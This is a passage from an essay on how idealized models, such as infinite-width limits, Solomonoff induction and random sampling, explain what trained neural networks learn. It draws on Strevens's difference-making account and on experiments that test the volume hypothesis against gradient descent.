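The kernel limits also give a misleading picture of which functions are hard to learn. Learners with a fixed kernel provably need a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs to learn some parity functions, even though small networks can compute them. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that the mean-field limit does better. They measure a function's complexity by

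s = −(1/N) · log P(a random network of width N computes the function to within a given error),

taken as N goes to infinity. This resembles a description length per unit. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth, the functions an infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn from polynomially many examples are the same ones that a network of polynomial width can learn. These are also the functions for which s grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. For each low-complexity solution of the infinite network, they construct a finite network that gives nearly the same output at every input.

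Their theorem proves that the infinite system shares the property in question with finite ones, and the ellipsoid example has no such proof. But the theorem concerns Bayesian posteriors, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that practical training finds them. They also assume that a unit's output is bounded, which excludes the popular ReLU unit, whose output can grow without limit. A polynomial width can also be enormous, since with 100 inputs, a width of 100^10 counts as polynomial but means 10^20 units. The theorem makes the mean-field limit a reasonable guide to what Bayesian networks can learn in principle, but it provides no error estimate for a real network.

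Infinite depth raises the same difficulty. In many deep networks, each layer adds to a running total, and theorists have to shrink these contributions as they add layers. Simon and colleagues report that dividing each contribution by the depth makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by its square root makes the total wander like a random walk. Transformers scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

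### Guess and check in wide and deep networks

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) compares gradient descent with guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. It proves that width and depth can have opposite effects on how well guess and check generalizes. Guess and check generalizes well if the volume hypothesis is true, meaning that most of the weight settings that fit the training data, by volume, also generalize well.

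The learner has to reconstruct a hidden matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. In the experiments the matrix has five rows and five columns, and the learner gets 15 measurements, each a known weighted sum of the entries. Fifteen equations alone can't determine 25 unknown entries, but the hidden matrix has rank one, which means every row is a multiple of the same row, so nine numbers are enough to specify it. A learner that tends to find low-rank matrices therefore has a good chance of recovering it. The test error measures how far off the learner's predictions are for weighted sums that don't follow from the 15 measurements.

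The network represents its answer as a product of matrices,

W = W_d ··· W₂W₁,

possibly with a nonlinear step after each multiplication except the last. The number of matrices, d, is the depth, and the size of the inner ones, k, is the width. Alexander and colleagues keep the width large enough for the network to represent every possible table, so only its inductive bias can lead it to a low-rank answer.

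Their first theorem shows that as width increases at a fixed depth, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a single set of weights and ignoring the data. The theorem covers the linear case and any activation, or nonlinear step, that is anti-symmetric, meaning that changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. If the weights are Gaussian, fitting the training data improves on ignoring it by at most a constant divided by √k.

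The case of two linear layers shows why. Each entry of W is a sum of k products of random numbers. As k grows, the entries approach the Gaussian-process limit, where in this case they are independent and normally distributed. In that limit, the 15 training measurements give no information about the remaining 10 independent sums.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent succeeds in this setting. If it starts from very small weights and the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, the probability that it comes close to the hidden matrix approaches one as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe they are the first to prove that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

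The second theorem fixes the width and increases the depth. Guess and check becomes perfect in this limit, with a probability of failure of at most a constant divided by the depth d. The assumptions are stricter here. The layers are linear, the hidden matrix has rank one, the measurements meet a condition like the one just described, and the Gaussian weights are rescaled so that their product always has size one. Multiplying many random matrices together stretches one direction far more than the others, which brings the product close to rank one. Deep random networks therefore already tend to produce the kind of matrix that the theorem assumes as its target. The theorem does not cover targets of higher rank, where the same tendency might do harm.

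The experiments agreed with both theorems. Alexander and colleagues ran eight trials at each width and depth, with up to ten layers. The performance of guess and check fell to chance as the two-layer networks got wider, and approached that of gradient descent as networks of width five got deeper. Gradient descent generalized well throughout, though less well with one activation function that the theorems don't cover.

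Neither theorem gives the value of its constant, so nobody can use them to calculate how a network of a particular width or depth will behave. The theorems also use different priors, since only the second rescales the weights. The first fixes in advance how closely a guess must fit the data, so it doesn't show whether requiring a closer fit at each width would make guess and check succeed.

Even so, these results show that the claim "the volume hypothesis holds for large networks" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the width, the depth and the scale of the weights change together. A network with two layers and a width of ten thousand is large, and so is one with ten thousand layers and a width of five. In this setting, the accuracy of guess and check approaches chance as only the width grows, and approaches 100% as only the depth grows. Engineers usually make language models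 both wider and deeper, which neither theorem covers.

A prior's bias toward simple functions can also disappear as networks get wider. Random weights in a very wide linear factorization have no bias toward low rank, though the bias is strong in a very deep one. So agreement between trained and sampled networks at one size is weak evidence about a much wider or deeper network, unless experiments also show how the agreement changes with size.

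### Unlimited computation

Solomonoff induction can be seen as the limit system for a series of bounded learners, each of which runs programs up to some length for some number of steps. Its forecasts converge to the correct ones on every sequence that a computer program can generate, but no learner that a computer can run does this.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, the proof constructs an infinite sequence of bits. If the predictor assigns a probability above one half to the next bit being 1, the next bit is 0. Otherwise it is 1. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and applying this rule. Yet the predictor never assigns more than one half to the bit that actually comes next, so it never learns the sequence.

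As with the ellipsoid and the cylinder, the limit system here has a property that the finite systems lack. Every bounded learner, however much computation it has, fails on some sequence that a program can generate, and only the infinite learner fails on none. So the fact that Solomonoff induction learns any computable pattern doesn't show that a powerful but finite AI system will.

Individual forecasts transfer better. For any given sequence of observations, the forecasts of suitably designed bounded learners converge to Solomonoff's as the budget grows. But they don't necessarily get closer with every increase, and no general procedure can work out how large a budget is needed for a given accuracy. Such a procedure would let a computer produce Solomonoff's forecasts to any desired accuracy, which Putnam's argument rules out.

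The earlier bound on Solomonoff induction's extra loss does carry over to bounded learners, because it doesn't depend on unlimited computation. It applies to any learner that averages the forecasts of a pool of predictors and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. If such a learner runs on a laptop and starts with equal weights on 1,024 predictors, its loss exceeds that of the best predictor by at most 10 bits.

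Gradient descent doesn't average over programs, so applying the guarantee to a trained network requires showing that the network predicts about as well as such an average would. That is a claim about a finite system, and the existence of Solomonoff induction doesn't help establish it.

Norton's advice to keep the approximation and drop the infinite system also applies to experiments on simplicity. Some researchers have found that random networks favour functions whose outputs a standard compression program can shorten. Sterkenburg is sceptical of the link to Solomonoff induction but finds this result interesting and possibly significant. The result describes real networks inexactly, and it is just as informative without Solomonoff's ideal learner.

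### A check to run before using a limit

Anyone who wants to apply a limit to real networks should first write down what grows, what stays fixed, and how the weights and outputs scale. They can then ask whether the limit exists, whether the limit system shares the limit property, and how large the error is at the network sizes used in practice.

Suppose a theorist calculates that 90% of infinitely wide transformers trained on one long maze would solve mazes they have never seen. The first check is whether the percentage for finite transformers approaches a fixed value as they get wider, with the depth, maze and scaling specified. If it keeps changing, or if different reasonable scalings give different values, no single percentage describes "very wide transformers".

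The second step is to compare the value that finite transformers approach with the value for the infinite one. A theorem may establish that they agree, as Vaintrob and Hänni's does for learnability. Otherwise the evidence has to come from experiments at several widths, which also help with the third question. Suppose the success rates at widths of 250, 1,000 and 4,000 are 70%, 80% and 85%. The gap to 90% halves each time the width quadruples, as it would if the error were proportional to 1/√width. The rate at a width of 16,000 should then be about 87.5%, which an experimenter can test.

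If the rates are 70%, 71% and 71% instead, the networks are probably approaching a value near 71%, and the infinite transformer is a poor stand-in for them, as the cylinder is for the ellipsoid. The theorist can still use 71% as an estimate for somewhat wider networks, without referring to an infinite one. Extrapolating much further is riskier because behaviour can change abruptly. In Göring and colleagues' parity task, experiments that stopped just short of the critical dataset size would have shown little sign that the networks could learn the task.

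## Identifying the factors that make a difference

A model can closely match large finite networks and still leave out what caused the match. The simplicity prior leaves out gradient descent, which is a problem if gradient descent makes a difference to the outcome in question. Strevens's account of explanation gives a procedure for determining whether a factor makes a difference.

### Removing and weakening premises

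Almost everything has some physical influence on almost everything nearby. When a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it, the gravity of a heavy bystander slightly changes where the shards land, but nobody would say the bystander broke the jar. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) uses this example to show how to separate the causes that matter from those that don't.

The procedure begins with the choice of an outcome. "The jar broke into exactly these pieces" depends on far more than "the jar broke" does. The next step is to list true statements about the causes from which the outcome follows: how the prince threw the ball, where the jar stood, that nothing got in the way, and the relevant laws of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the derivation of the outcome from these statements has to mirror the causal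 process, so it must run from the throw to the breaking and not from the shards back to the throw.

Strevens then removes statements one at a time, without denying them. Without the statement about gravity, the list leaves open how strong gravity is, so it could be strong enough to pull the ball to the ground before the ball reaches the jar. It no longer follows that the jar breaks, so gravity made a difference. The statement about the bystander can be removed, because it still follows that the jar breaks.

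When Strevens can't remove a statement, he can often weaken it. If the ball weighed 2 kg, "the ball weighed between 1 and 10 kg" is enough to derive the breaking, so the ball's approximate weight made a difference but its exact weight did not. The difference-makers are whatever remains when Strevens can't remove or weaken anything else and still derive the outcome.

An explanation can be weakened too far. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, imagines that Sam has eaten a carton of raw eggs and is now vomiting. "Sam ate raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka" is weaker than "Sam ate raw eggs", and the vomiting still follows, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens rules it out by requiring cohesion, which means that the processes a statement allows must form a connected range from the point of view of basic physics. Throws at different speeds form such a range,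 but eating the eggs and drinking the vodka do not, because no intermediate processes connect them.

Cohesion is a problem for the idea that networks have a "simplicity bias". A network might learn a simple function because simple functions have more weight settings, or because gradient descent picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. If some networks do it for one reason and some for the other, "training favours simple functions" covers two different causes, as "eggs or vodka" does. Weatherson finds the same problem in economics. Oil companies that had already drilled next to a tract of seabed made large profits, on average, when they bid for the tract, while other bidders roughly broke even. A game-theoretic model predicts this if the companies follow equilibrium strategies, meaning that none could gain by changing only its own bid. But companies might follow these strategies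 because their managers are rational or because companies that bid badly go out of business, and these processes have little in common physically.

Strevens would allow such explanations as long as scientists treat the unexplained part as a black box that they could open later. That is reasonable for summarizing results on networks already trained. But someone who applies the summary to a new kind of network needs to know what is in the box, because the new network may have only one of the causes.

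The procedure also leaves room for judgement. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Strevens's *Depth* points out that he wants explanations to be general, cohesive and accurate, and lets these aims compete, but doesn't say precisely how to measure or combine them. Two careful people could therefore stop weakening the model at different points.

### Molecular collisions and Boyle's law

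The derivation of Boyle's law shows how the procedure applies to an idealization. Suppose that a molecule of mass m flies back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. It hits the right-hand wall every 2L/v seconds and transfers momentum 2mv each time, so its average force on that wall is mv²/L. Adding up N molecules that fly equally in all directions gives

PV = N·m·⟨v²⟩/3,

where P is the pressure, V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. At a fixed temperature nothing on the right-hand side changes, so halving the volume doubles the pressure.

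The derivation assumes that molecules never collide with one another. If two identical molecules did collide head-on, they would exchange velocities, and the walls would receive the same hits as if the molecules had passed through each other. Glancing collisions would change individual speeds and directions but conserve energy, so ⟨v²⟩ would stay the same. Boyle's law therefore follows from a much weaker premise, that the molecules take up very little of the container, however often they collide.

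In a passage that Rice quotes, Strevens divides an idealized model into two parts. One contains the difference-makers, and the other, which is false if taken literally, is included to indicate things that make no difference. On this view, a physicist who writes "assume no collisions" is giving readers the true and useful information that collisions don't matter for Boyle's law.

How far an idealization departs from reality is no guide to whether the departure matters. A molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second, but a model of a gas can ignore these collisions when predicting pressure because they hardly affect it. Brian Weatherson made this point in his essay *Idealisations in Economics* (2004).

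Many idealizations set a quantity to zero, and Strevens reads "zero" as "within some range that includes zero". For example, Weatherson describes four petrol stations on one corner that usually charge the same price. An economist explains this partly by assuming that drivers can compare prices with no effort. Comparing prices does take some effort, but the explanation works as long as the effort is small. The range has to be much narrower if the economist wants to explain why the stations put up such large price signs, because the signs exist to reduce that effort. Similarly, "the training method makes no difference" usually means that its effect is too small to change a particular result, and how small the effect must be depends on the result.

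### How the answer depends on the outcome

In an invented example, an engineer trains 1,000 networks by gradient descent to tell ripe fruit from unripe fruit. In the training photographs, every ripe fruit is red and speckled, and every unripe fruit is green and smooth. A network can fit the photographs by learning a rule about colour, a rule about texture, or a lookup table of the photographs. The engineer also finds 1,000 networks by guess and check, then examines what each one learned.

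| What the network learned | Guess and check | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 660 | 60 |
| Texture rule | 330 | 930 |
| Lookup table | 10 | 10 |

Suppose we want to explain why at least 95% of the networks correctly label new photographs of the same kind. Both rules label these photographs correctly, so 99% of the networks do well with either method. We can replace the statement "the engineer used gradient descent" with a weaker one, "the engineer used a method that fits the photographs and gives lookup tables at most five times the odds they have under guess and check". Even at five times the odds, fewer than 5% of the networks would contain lookup tables. The choice of gradient descent over guess and check therefore makes no difference to this outcome.

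Now suppose the outcome is that most of the networks classify a green, speckled fruit as ripe, which requires the texture rule. Guess and check favours the colour rule by 2 to 1, while gradient descent favours the texture rule by 15.5 to 1, so the choice of method changes the odds by a factor of 31. If the engineer drops the statement about gradient descent, the outcome no longer follows. The training method doesn't affect whether these networks generalize, but it largely determines which of the two rules they learn.

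The outcomes here are percentages, whereas Strevens's 2007 paper covers only events that the laws of nature guarantee. A training run is such an event if the engineer fixes every random choice in advance. The full list of those choices would entail the final weights, but that list would explain only one network. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens argues in the book that a probabilistic explanation is sometimes better even for a deterministic process. That seems right for training, because people usually want to know what a kind of training tends to produce.

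Each new prediction from an idealized model needs its own test, because it is easy to extend confidence from one outcome to others without justification. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a model with false assumptions is acceptable if its predictions come true, and also that its success in some areas supports using the same assumptions elsewhere. Weatherson accepts the first claim and rejects the second. People's departures from perfect rationality might have little effect on prices but still affect how much employers discriminate.

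Bob McGrew, commenting on Weatherson's essay, suggests an exception for cases where we know why the idealization worked and the same reason still applies. Collisions leave the average number of hits on a boundary almost unchanged, so a physicist can ignore them in other problems that depend only on such averages. In the fruit example, guess and check might predict generalization well because lookup tables fill so little of the space of weights that no ordinary training method finds them often. That reason would also apply to other questions about rules and lookup tables, but not to the choice between a colour rule and a texture rule, because both fill a large share of the space.

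### Evidence that a model has the difference-makers

A model can fit existing results without identifying what caused them. Strevens tells a story in which a sultan orders horns to sound at the same moment on both sides of the Bosphorus. The troops on the Asian side can't hear the European horn, but they assemble whenever it sounds, so it predicts their behaviour perfectly without affecting it. In the same way, guess and check and gradient descent could produce similar functions because both depend on the network's architecture and the training data, even if gradient descent does nothing like sampling.

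Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom fit measurements well even though it was badly distorted. It has electrons travelling in definite orbits, which they don't do. Luo and Chua recount that Bohr could still calculate the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, from a few other known constants. The close match with measurement was a main reason physicists adopted the model.

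Researchers can test whether a factor makes a difference by replacing it and seeing whether the outcome changes. They can do this inside a model, by correcting one false assumption and recalculating. Rice quotes Elgin and Sober, who call an idealization harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the prediction much. NetLogo, a program for building simulations, includes a gas model with instructions for counting how often particles hit the walls, first with collisions between particles switched on and then with them off. Researchers can also replace a factor in the real system, for example by swapping gradient descent for another way of finding networks that fit the data.

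A factor can make a difference even if the outcome would have been the same without it, because there may be a backup cause. Suppose the prince's grandmother stands by with a second cannonball, ready to throw if he misses. The jar would still have broken without his throw, but his throw is what broke it. Strevens's account correctly identifies his throw as the cause because the true statements about the throw entail the breaking without mentioning the grandmother.

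Alexander and colleagues' matrix experiments may contain a backup of this kind. In wide two-layer networks, gradient descent recovered the hidden matrix while guess and check did no better than chance. Gradient descent must therefore have had some useful bias that the random weights lacked. In deep networks both methods worked, so swapping one for the other doesn't by itself show whether gradient descent succeeded there because of the prior or because of the same bias it had in the wide networks.

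Varying the supposed cause helps to settle this, especially if the model predicts how large the effect should be. The formula for pressure predicts that 10% more molecules in the same container at the same temperature will produce 10% more pressure. In the fruit example, suppose the engineer changes the architecture so that guess and check favours the colour rule by 8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If gradient descent still multiplies the odds in favour of texture by 31, the share of trained networks with the colour rule should rise from 6% to about 20%. A rise of that size would be good evidence that the prior influences the choice of rule, even though guess and check gives the wrong percentages. If the share stays at 6%, the prior probably has little influence on the choice.

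A model should also predict when an outcome won't occur. The derivation of Boyle's law assumes that molecules take up a negligible part of the container, so the law should fail for a highly compressed gas, where they take up a noticeable part. Trained networks generalize so often that a model which always predicts generalization gains little support from being right. The simplicity prior also predicts failures. By the rough count given earlier, a learner with this prior should usually find a 30-bit function from 64 yes-or-no labels but not from 20. If networks regularly found such functions from 20 labels, something other than the prior would have to be helping them.

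Models that lack the factor are also worth testing, since they may do just as well. One such model might explain the identical petrol prices by having every station add the same markup to its costs. Weatherson points out that the stations' costs differ, which counts against this. In a rival to the simplicity prior, networks might learn whichever rule reduces the loss fastest. Short rules are often quick to learn, so most experiments would support both models. To distinguish them, researchers would need a task in which the shortest rule is slow to learn and a longer one is quick.

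None of these tests is decisive alone, and some establish more than others. I would not put much weight on replacement without variation, because a backup cause can produce the same result.

 

### Models that distort as a whole

Strevens's account assumes that a model has a true part and a false part, which Rice denies for many of the best scientific models. Rice thinks scientists couldn't use the mathematics at all without the false assumptions, so removing those assumptions leaves nothing that could be the true part. For example, physicists derive kinetic theory's bell curve for molecular velocities by assuming that molecules don't interact and that their velocities are statistically independent. Rice calls such models holistic distortions.

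Strevens has a good reply, at least for Boyle's law. The derivation above uses only the average squared speed, so a physicist can replace the bell curve with any distribution that has the same average squared speed and get the same pressure, as long as the molecules are evenly spread and move equally in all directions.

Rice also argues that idealizations often distort factors that do make a difference. The Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics predicts how often two versions of a gene, A₁ and A₂, will appear together. If A₁ makes up 60% of the copies and A₂ makes up 40%, then 36% of the next generation will have two copies of A₁, 48% will have one of each, and 16% will have two copies of A₂. The model assumes an infinite population, which eliminates drift, the random changes in these shares. Every real population is finite, so it has some drift.

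Reading "infinite" as "large enough" answers part of this objection. Drift typically moves the 60% share by about five percentage points in a generation in a breeding population of 50, but by only about half a point in a population of 5,000, which hardly affects a forecast for the next generation. Over a hundred thousand generations, though, drift could eliminate one version of the gene even in the larger population. Whether the model distorts a difference-maker therefore depends on which outcome a biologist wants to explain.

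Rice's objection is harder to answer for some models of training. The Gaussian-process calculation combines random weights with infinite width, and its simple formulas apply only when both assumptions hold. Researchers can still test such a model as a whole by checking whether it predicts the effects of changes and the cases where networks fail, and whether it does better than rival models. These tests don't require splitting the model into parts, and neither does comparing it with a less idealized model, as Luo and Chua recommend.

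### Explaining why details are irrelevant

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, propose a different justification: some models explain behaviour that many systems share because we can explain why the differences between those systems don't affect it. Their main example is a simulation of a fluid in which particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid. Molecules in a real fluid aren't confined to a grid, but averaging over many simulated particles gives the correct pattern of smooth flow through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

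The justification uses renormalization, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly replaces small groups of components with their averages. This removes details that don't affect the large-scale behaviour. Systems that end up at the same point belong to the same universality class, and in this case the members share a few features, such as conservation and symmetry.

Adding random numbers works in a similar way. Suppose we score many independent coin flips as +1 or −1, add them in pairs, divide each sum by √2, and keep repeating the adding and dividing on the results. The spread stays the same, but the distribution gets closer to a bell curve. Excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is zero for a bell curve, starts at −2 and halves at every step, reaching about −0.002 after ten steps. Fair dice, shifted and rescaled to have the same average and spread, lead to the same curve. The calculation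 explains why it doesn't matter whether we start with coins or dice.

Very wide networks with random weights approach a Gaussian process for the same reason, so many details of how engineers draw the individual weights become irrelevant. To justify replacing gradient descent with random sampling in the same way, a theorist would have to show that the difference between the two methods also disappears as networks grow. The factor of 31 in the fruit example would have to shrink towards 1. If it stayed at 31, the two methods would belong to different classes for predicting which rule a network learns, even if they belonged to the same class for predicting generalization.

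The philosopher Marc Lange objects that membership in a universality class is a feature the model and the real system share, so Batterman and Rice's account still relies on common features, as the older accounts do. He also asks why the simple model should explain the real fluid and not the other way round, since both belong to the class. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* answers the second objection by saying that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern found in many different systems, not use one model to explain the behaviour of one fluid. The dispute matters less for deciding whether to trust a model of training. A proof that the training method stops mattering would be a very good reason to leave the method out of the model, whatever philosophers call the explanation.

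### Patterns chosen for a purpose

Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that idealizations help people understand the world because they are false. Any event is part of many causal patterns, and false assumptions make the one a researcher cares about easier to see. For example, game theorists explain cooperation by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success. If biologists replaced this assumption with the actual genetics of a species, they would miss a pattern that covers both bacteria and governments.

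Researchers with different interests therefore want different idealizations of the same event. After a wildfire in North America, mountain bluebirds often settle the burnt area first, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. One biologist may ask how access to resources drives the takeover, and another may ask why some western bluebirds move in while others stay. Each can simplify what the other studies in detail.

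Potochnik goes further than Strevens, who holds that a cause's relevance depends on the outcome being explained. On her view, a researcher can also leave out a cause that makes some difference, if it is unimportant to the pattern of interest. For example, a theorist who studies how generalization improves with more data might reasonably ignore a small effect of the training method.

An appeal to purpose can become an excuse for not checking. Potochnik has described idealization in science as "rampant and unchecked", and Luo and Chua reply that models must still be tested against the world. Potochnik agrees that explanations must meet some requirement of accuracy. In the fruit example, a theorist studying generalization can ignore the choice between colour and texture. But a grocer who wants to sort green, speckled fruit needs to know which rule the network learned, and would infer the wrong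 one from guess and check.

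## Testing random sampling as a stand-in for gradient descent

The fruit sorters were a made-up example, but researchers have made the same comparison with real networks. They train many networks by gradient descent, find others by some form of random sampling, and check whether the two groups behave alike. If they do, a theorist can leave the training method out of the model and reason from the prior alone, at least about the kind of behaviour the experiment measured.

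Sampling random networks until one fits all the training labels is hard. Guessing 16 yes-or-no labels by coin flip succeeds once in 65,536 tries on average, and guessing 32 succeeds once in about 4.3 billion. Random networks don't produce labels by coin flip, but the number of tries needed also grows exponentially with the number of training examples. Nobody can run this procedure on a dataset of ordinary size, so experimenters have had to approximate the sampling or shrink the problem.

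### A million trained networks and a million samples

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made an early and unusually detailed comparison of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network trained on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated this list as the function it had learned. There are 2^100 possible lists, or about 10^30. They trained a million networks from different random weights, counted how often each list came up, and compared these counts with those from a million draws from the Bayesian posterior.

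The two methods had 913 lists in common, which made up 97.70% of the trained networks' output and 99.96% of the sampled networks' output. A few tens of lists covered 90% of either total, and for the frequent lists, the two frequencies typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the sampled ones. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior mainly determines what networks learn, and that the training method adds smaller corrections.

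The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it sound. Both methods get over 98% of the images right, which rules out nearly all the lists. The researchers also found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so the frequency of a list depends mainly on how often the network misclassifies each of the 100 images. If both kinds of network always classified 95 of the images correctly and sometimes misclassified the other five, only 32 lists could appear.

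Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this much overlap. The same experiment included the neural tangent kernel, the infinite-width limit of gradient descent in which features don't change during training. Its average error was 1.69%, between the other two, but the lists it produced covered only 65.8% of the trained networks' probability. On this task, an idealization that leaves out gradient descent predicted the trained networks better than an idealization of gradient descent did. The agreement with sampling also held, though less closely in some cases, for photographs of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of gradient descent.

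Because it was infeasible to draw random networks of width 1,024 until one fitted 10,000 images, the researchers used the infinite-width Gaussian process, which let them sample directly from a posterior. The experiment therefore tests one idealization, random sampling, by relying on another, infinite width. If the match had failed, the researchers could not have told which of the two was responsible. The match succeeded, possibly because the two errors cancelled, though it would be odd for this to happen on several datasets. The finite network's own posterior may also differ from the Gaussian process's. Mingard and colleagues mention that another group found larger differences from trained networks when it sampled finite networks by Monte Carlo methods.

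They also found that the substitution fails when 20% of the training labels are replaced with random ones. The lists that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the sampled probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks' probability. The trained networks misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for sampling.

Their explanation is that a function produced by many weight settings will probably also have many starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. If some functions have vastly more settings than others, this effect outweighs everything else that influences training. Random labels make the posterior more even, so the other influences become noticeable. On this account, sampling should predict training well only where the prior strongly favours one of the functions that fit the data.

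In both mismatches, training produced almost everything that sampling did, along with results that sampling missed. Even with clean labels, about 23,000 of a million trained networks (2.3%) gave lists of answers that never came up in a million samples. Someone who wants to know what training usually produces can ignore these lists, but they matter more to someone worried about rare results, because the sampled frequencies would suggest that they hardly ever occur.

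### Guess and check with 16 images

In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it without the infinite-width approximation. They used guess and check itself, choosing each weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeping the networks that fitted a very small training set. They compared these with trained networks that had a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Both groups had about the same test accuracy, so the researchers concluded that any bias of gradient descent is secondary.

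*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are much larger than engineers normally start with, and they produce very large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is already close to zero, so the gradients are tiny and training practically stops. A network that starts with smaller weights keeps improving after that point, because it can still lower its loss by moving the boundary between the two classes further from the images.

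With 16 images of zeros and sevens, gradient descent from Chiang's starting weights reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, and guess and check reached 82.8%. Gradient descent did much better with an ordinary choice of starting weights, reaching 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check didn't change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class these networks choose.

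Peleg and Hein also took networks found by guess and check, which already classified all 16 images correctly, and trained them further. Nearly all of them improved on the test images, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained in the usual way. So the volume hypothesis is false in this setting, because most of the weight settings that fit the data generalize worse than the ones gradient descent reaches.

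According to the rough count given earlier, a simplicity prior reliably finds a function only when there are more bits of data than it takes to describe that function. Sixteen yes-or-no labels provide only 16 bits. Random sampling does fairly poorly with so little data, as expected from the count, but gradient descent does well, so its success must depend partly on something other than the prior.

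Part of the dispute was about how to compare networks of different sizes. Doubling the weights in the last layer doubles the outputs and lowers the loss without changing any answers, so the loss has to be adjusted before networks can be compared. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the combined size of the weights, while Peleg and Hein divided them by an estimate of how steeply the output changes as the image changes. Among guess-and-check networks with similar adjusted loss, wider ones were more accurate under the first adjustment and less accurate under the second. The plain average accuracy, which needs no adjustment, hardly changed with width.

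Gradient descent did benefit from extra width. Extra depth made guess and check worse and either hurt gradient descent or made no difference to it. In Alexander and colleagues' matrix task, by contrast, guess and check succeeded because of depth. The training sets had at most 32 images, and each task had only two classes.

### Density estimates that favour the volume hypothesis

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, using methods from physics to estimate volumes. They defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. At a low training loss, the accuracy with the highest entropy is the one a randomly drawn network would most likely have. On four kinds of task, this accuracy was generally higher than that of networks trained by gradient descent.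 Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had earlier studied a toy problem in which a small network separates points on interlocking spirals, and found that very accurate networks made up most of the volume at zero training error.

The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks and that it disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough.

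### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two groups disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. To test this, they needed to know what random sampling would find with hundreds of training images in ten classes, which is far too many for guess and check. They used the Wang-Landau method, which two physicists published in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy.

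They allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1, so that measuring a volume becomes a matter of counting. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The aim is to find the Q with the most settings when A is perfect. Their basic network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings, so nobody can count them one by one. The method estimates the counts with a random walk through the settings. It starts from the assumption that g is the same everywhere, and then repeats three steps:

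1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the accuracies of the new network.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(old)/g(new), according to the current estimates, or with certainty if this ratio is above one. Otherwise stay put.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.

The last step drives the walk away from accuracies it has visited often. If settings with 70% test accuracy are a thousand times as common as settings with 80%, the walk at first spends nearly all its time at 70%. Each step there raises the estimate for 70%, until it is about a thousand times the estimate for 80%. A proposed move from 80% to 70% then succeeds only about once in a thousand tries. This offsets the larger number of settings at 70%, so the walk visits both accuracies equally often. Equal visits therefore indicate that the estimates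 have the right ratios.

When the visits are roughly equal, the software replaces f with its square root, so that later corrections are finer, and starts counting visits again. Pakman and colleagues stopped after 17 of these replacements. To save time, they considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak, and ran several walks at once on overlapping parts of this range. The longest computation still took 645 hours.

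The counts fall so steeply on either side of the peak that a random network with perfect training accuracy would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of networks of the same design trained by gradient descent with a standard technique for two-valued weights. These results are for the basic network when each training step used all the images. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small photographs of clothing. The last column is the error rate of the sampled networks divided by that of the trained ones.

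| Dataset and training images | Sampled accuracy | Trained accuracy | Lead of training, in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

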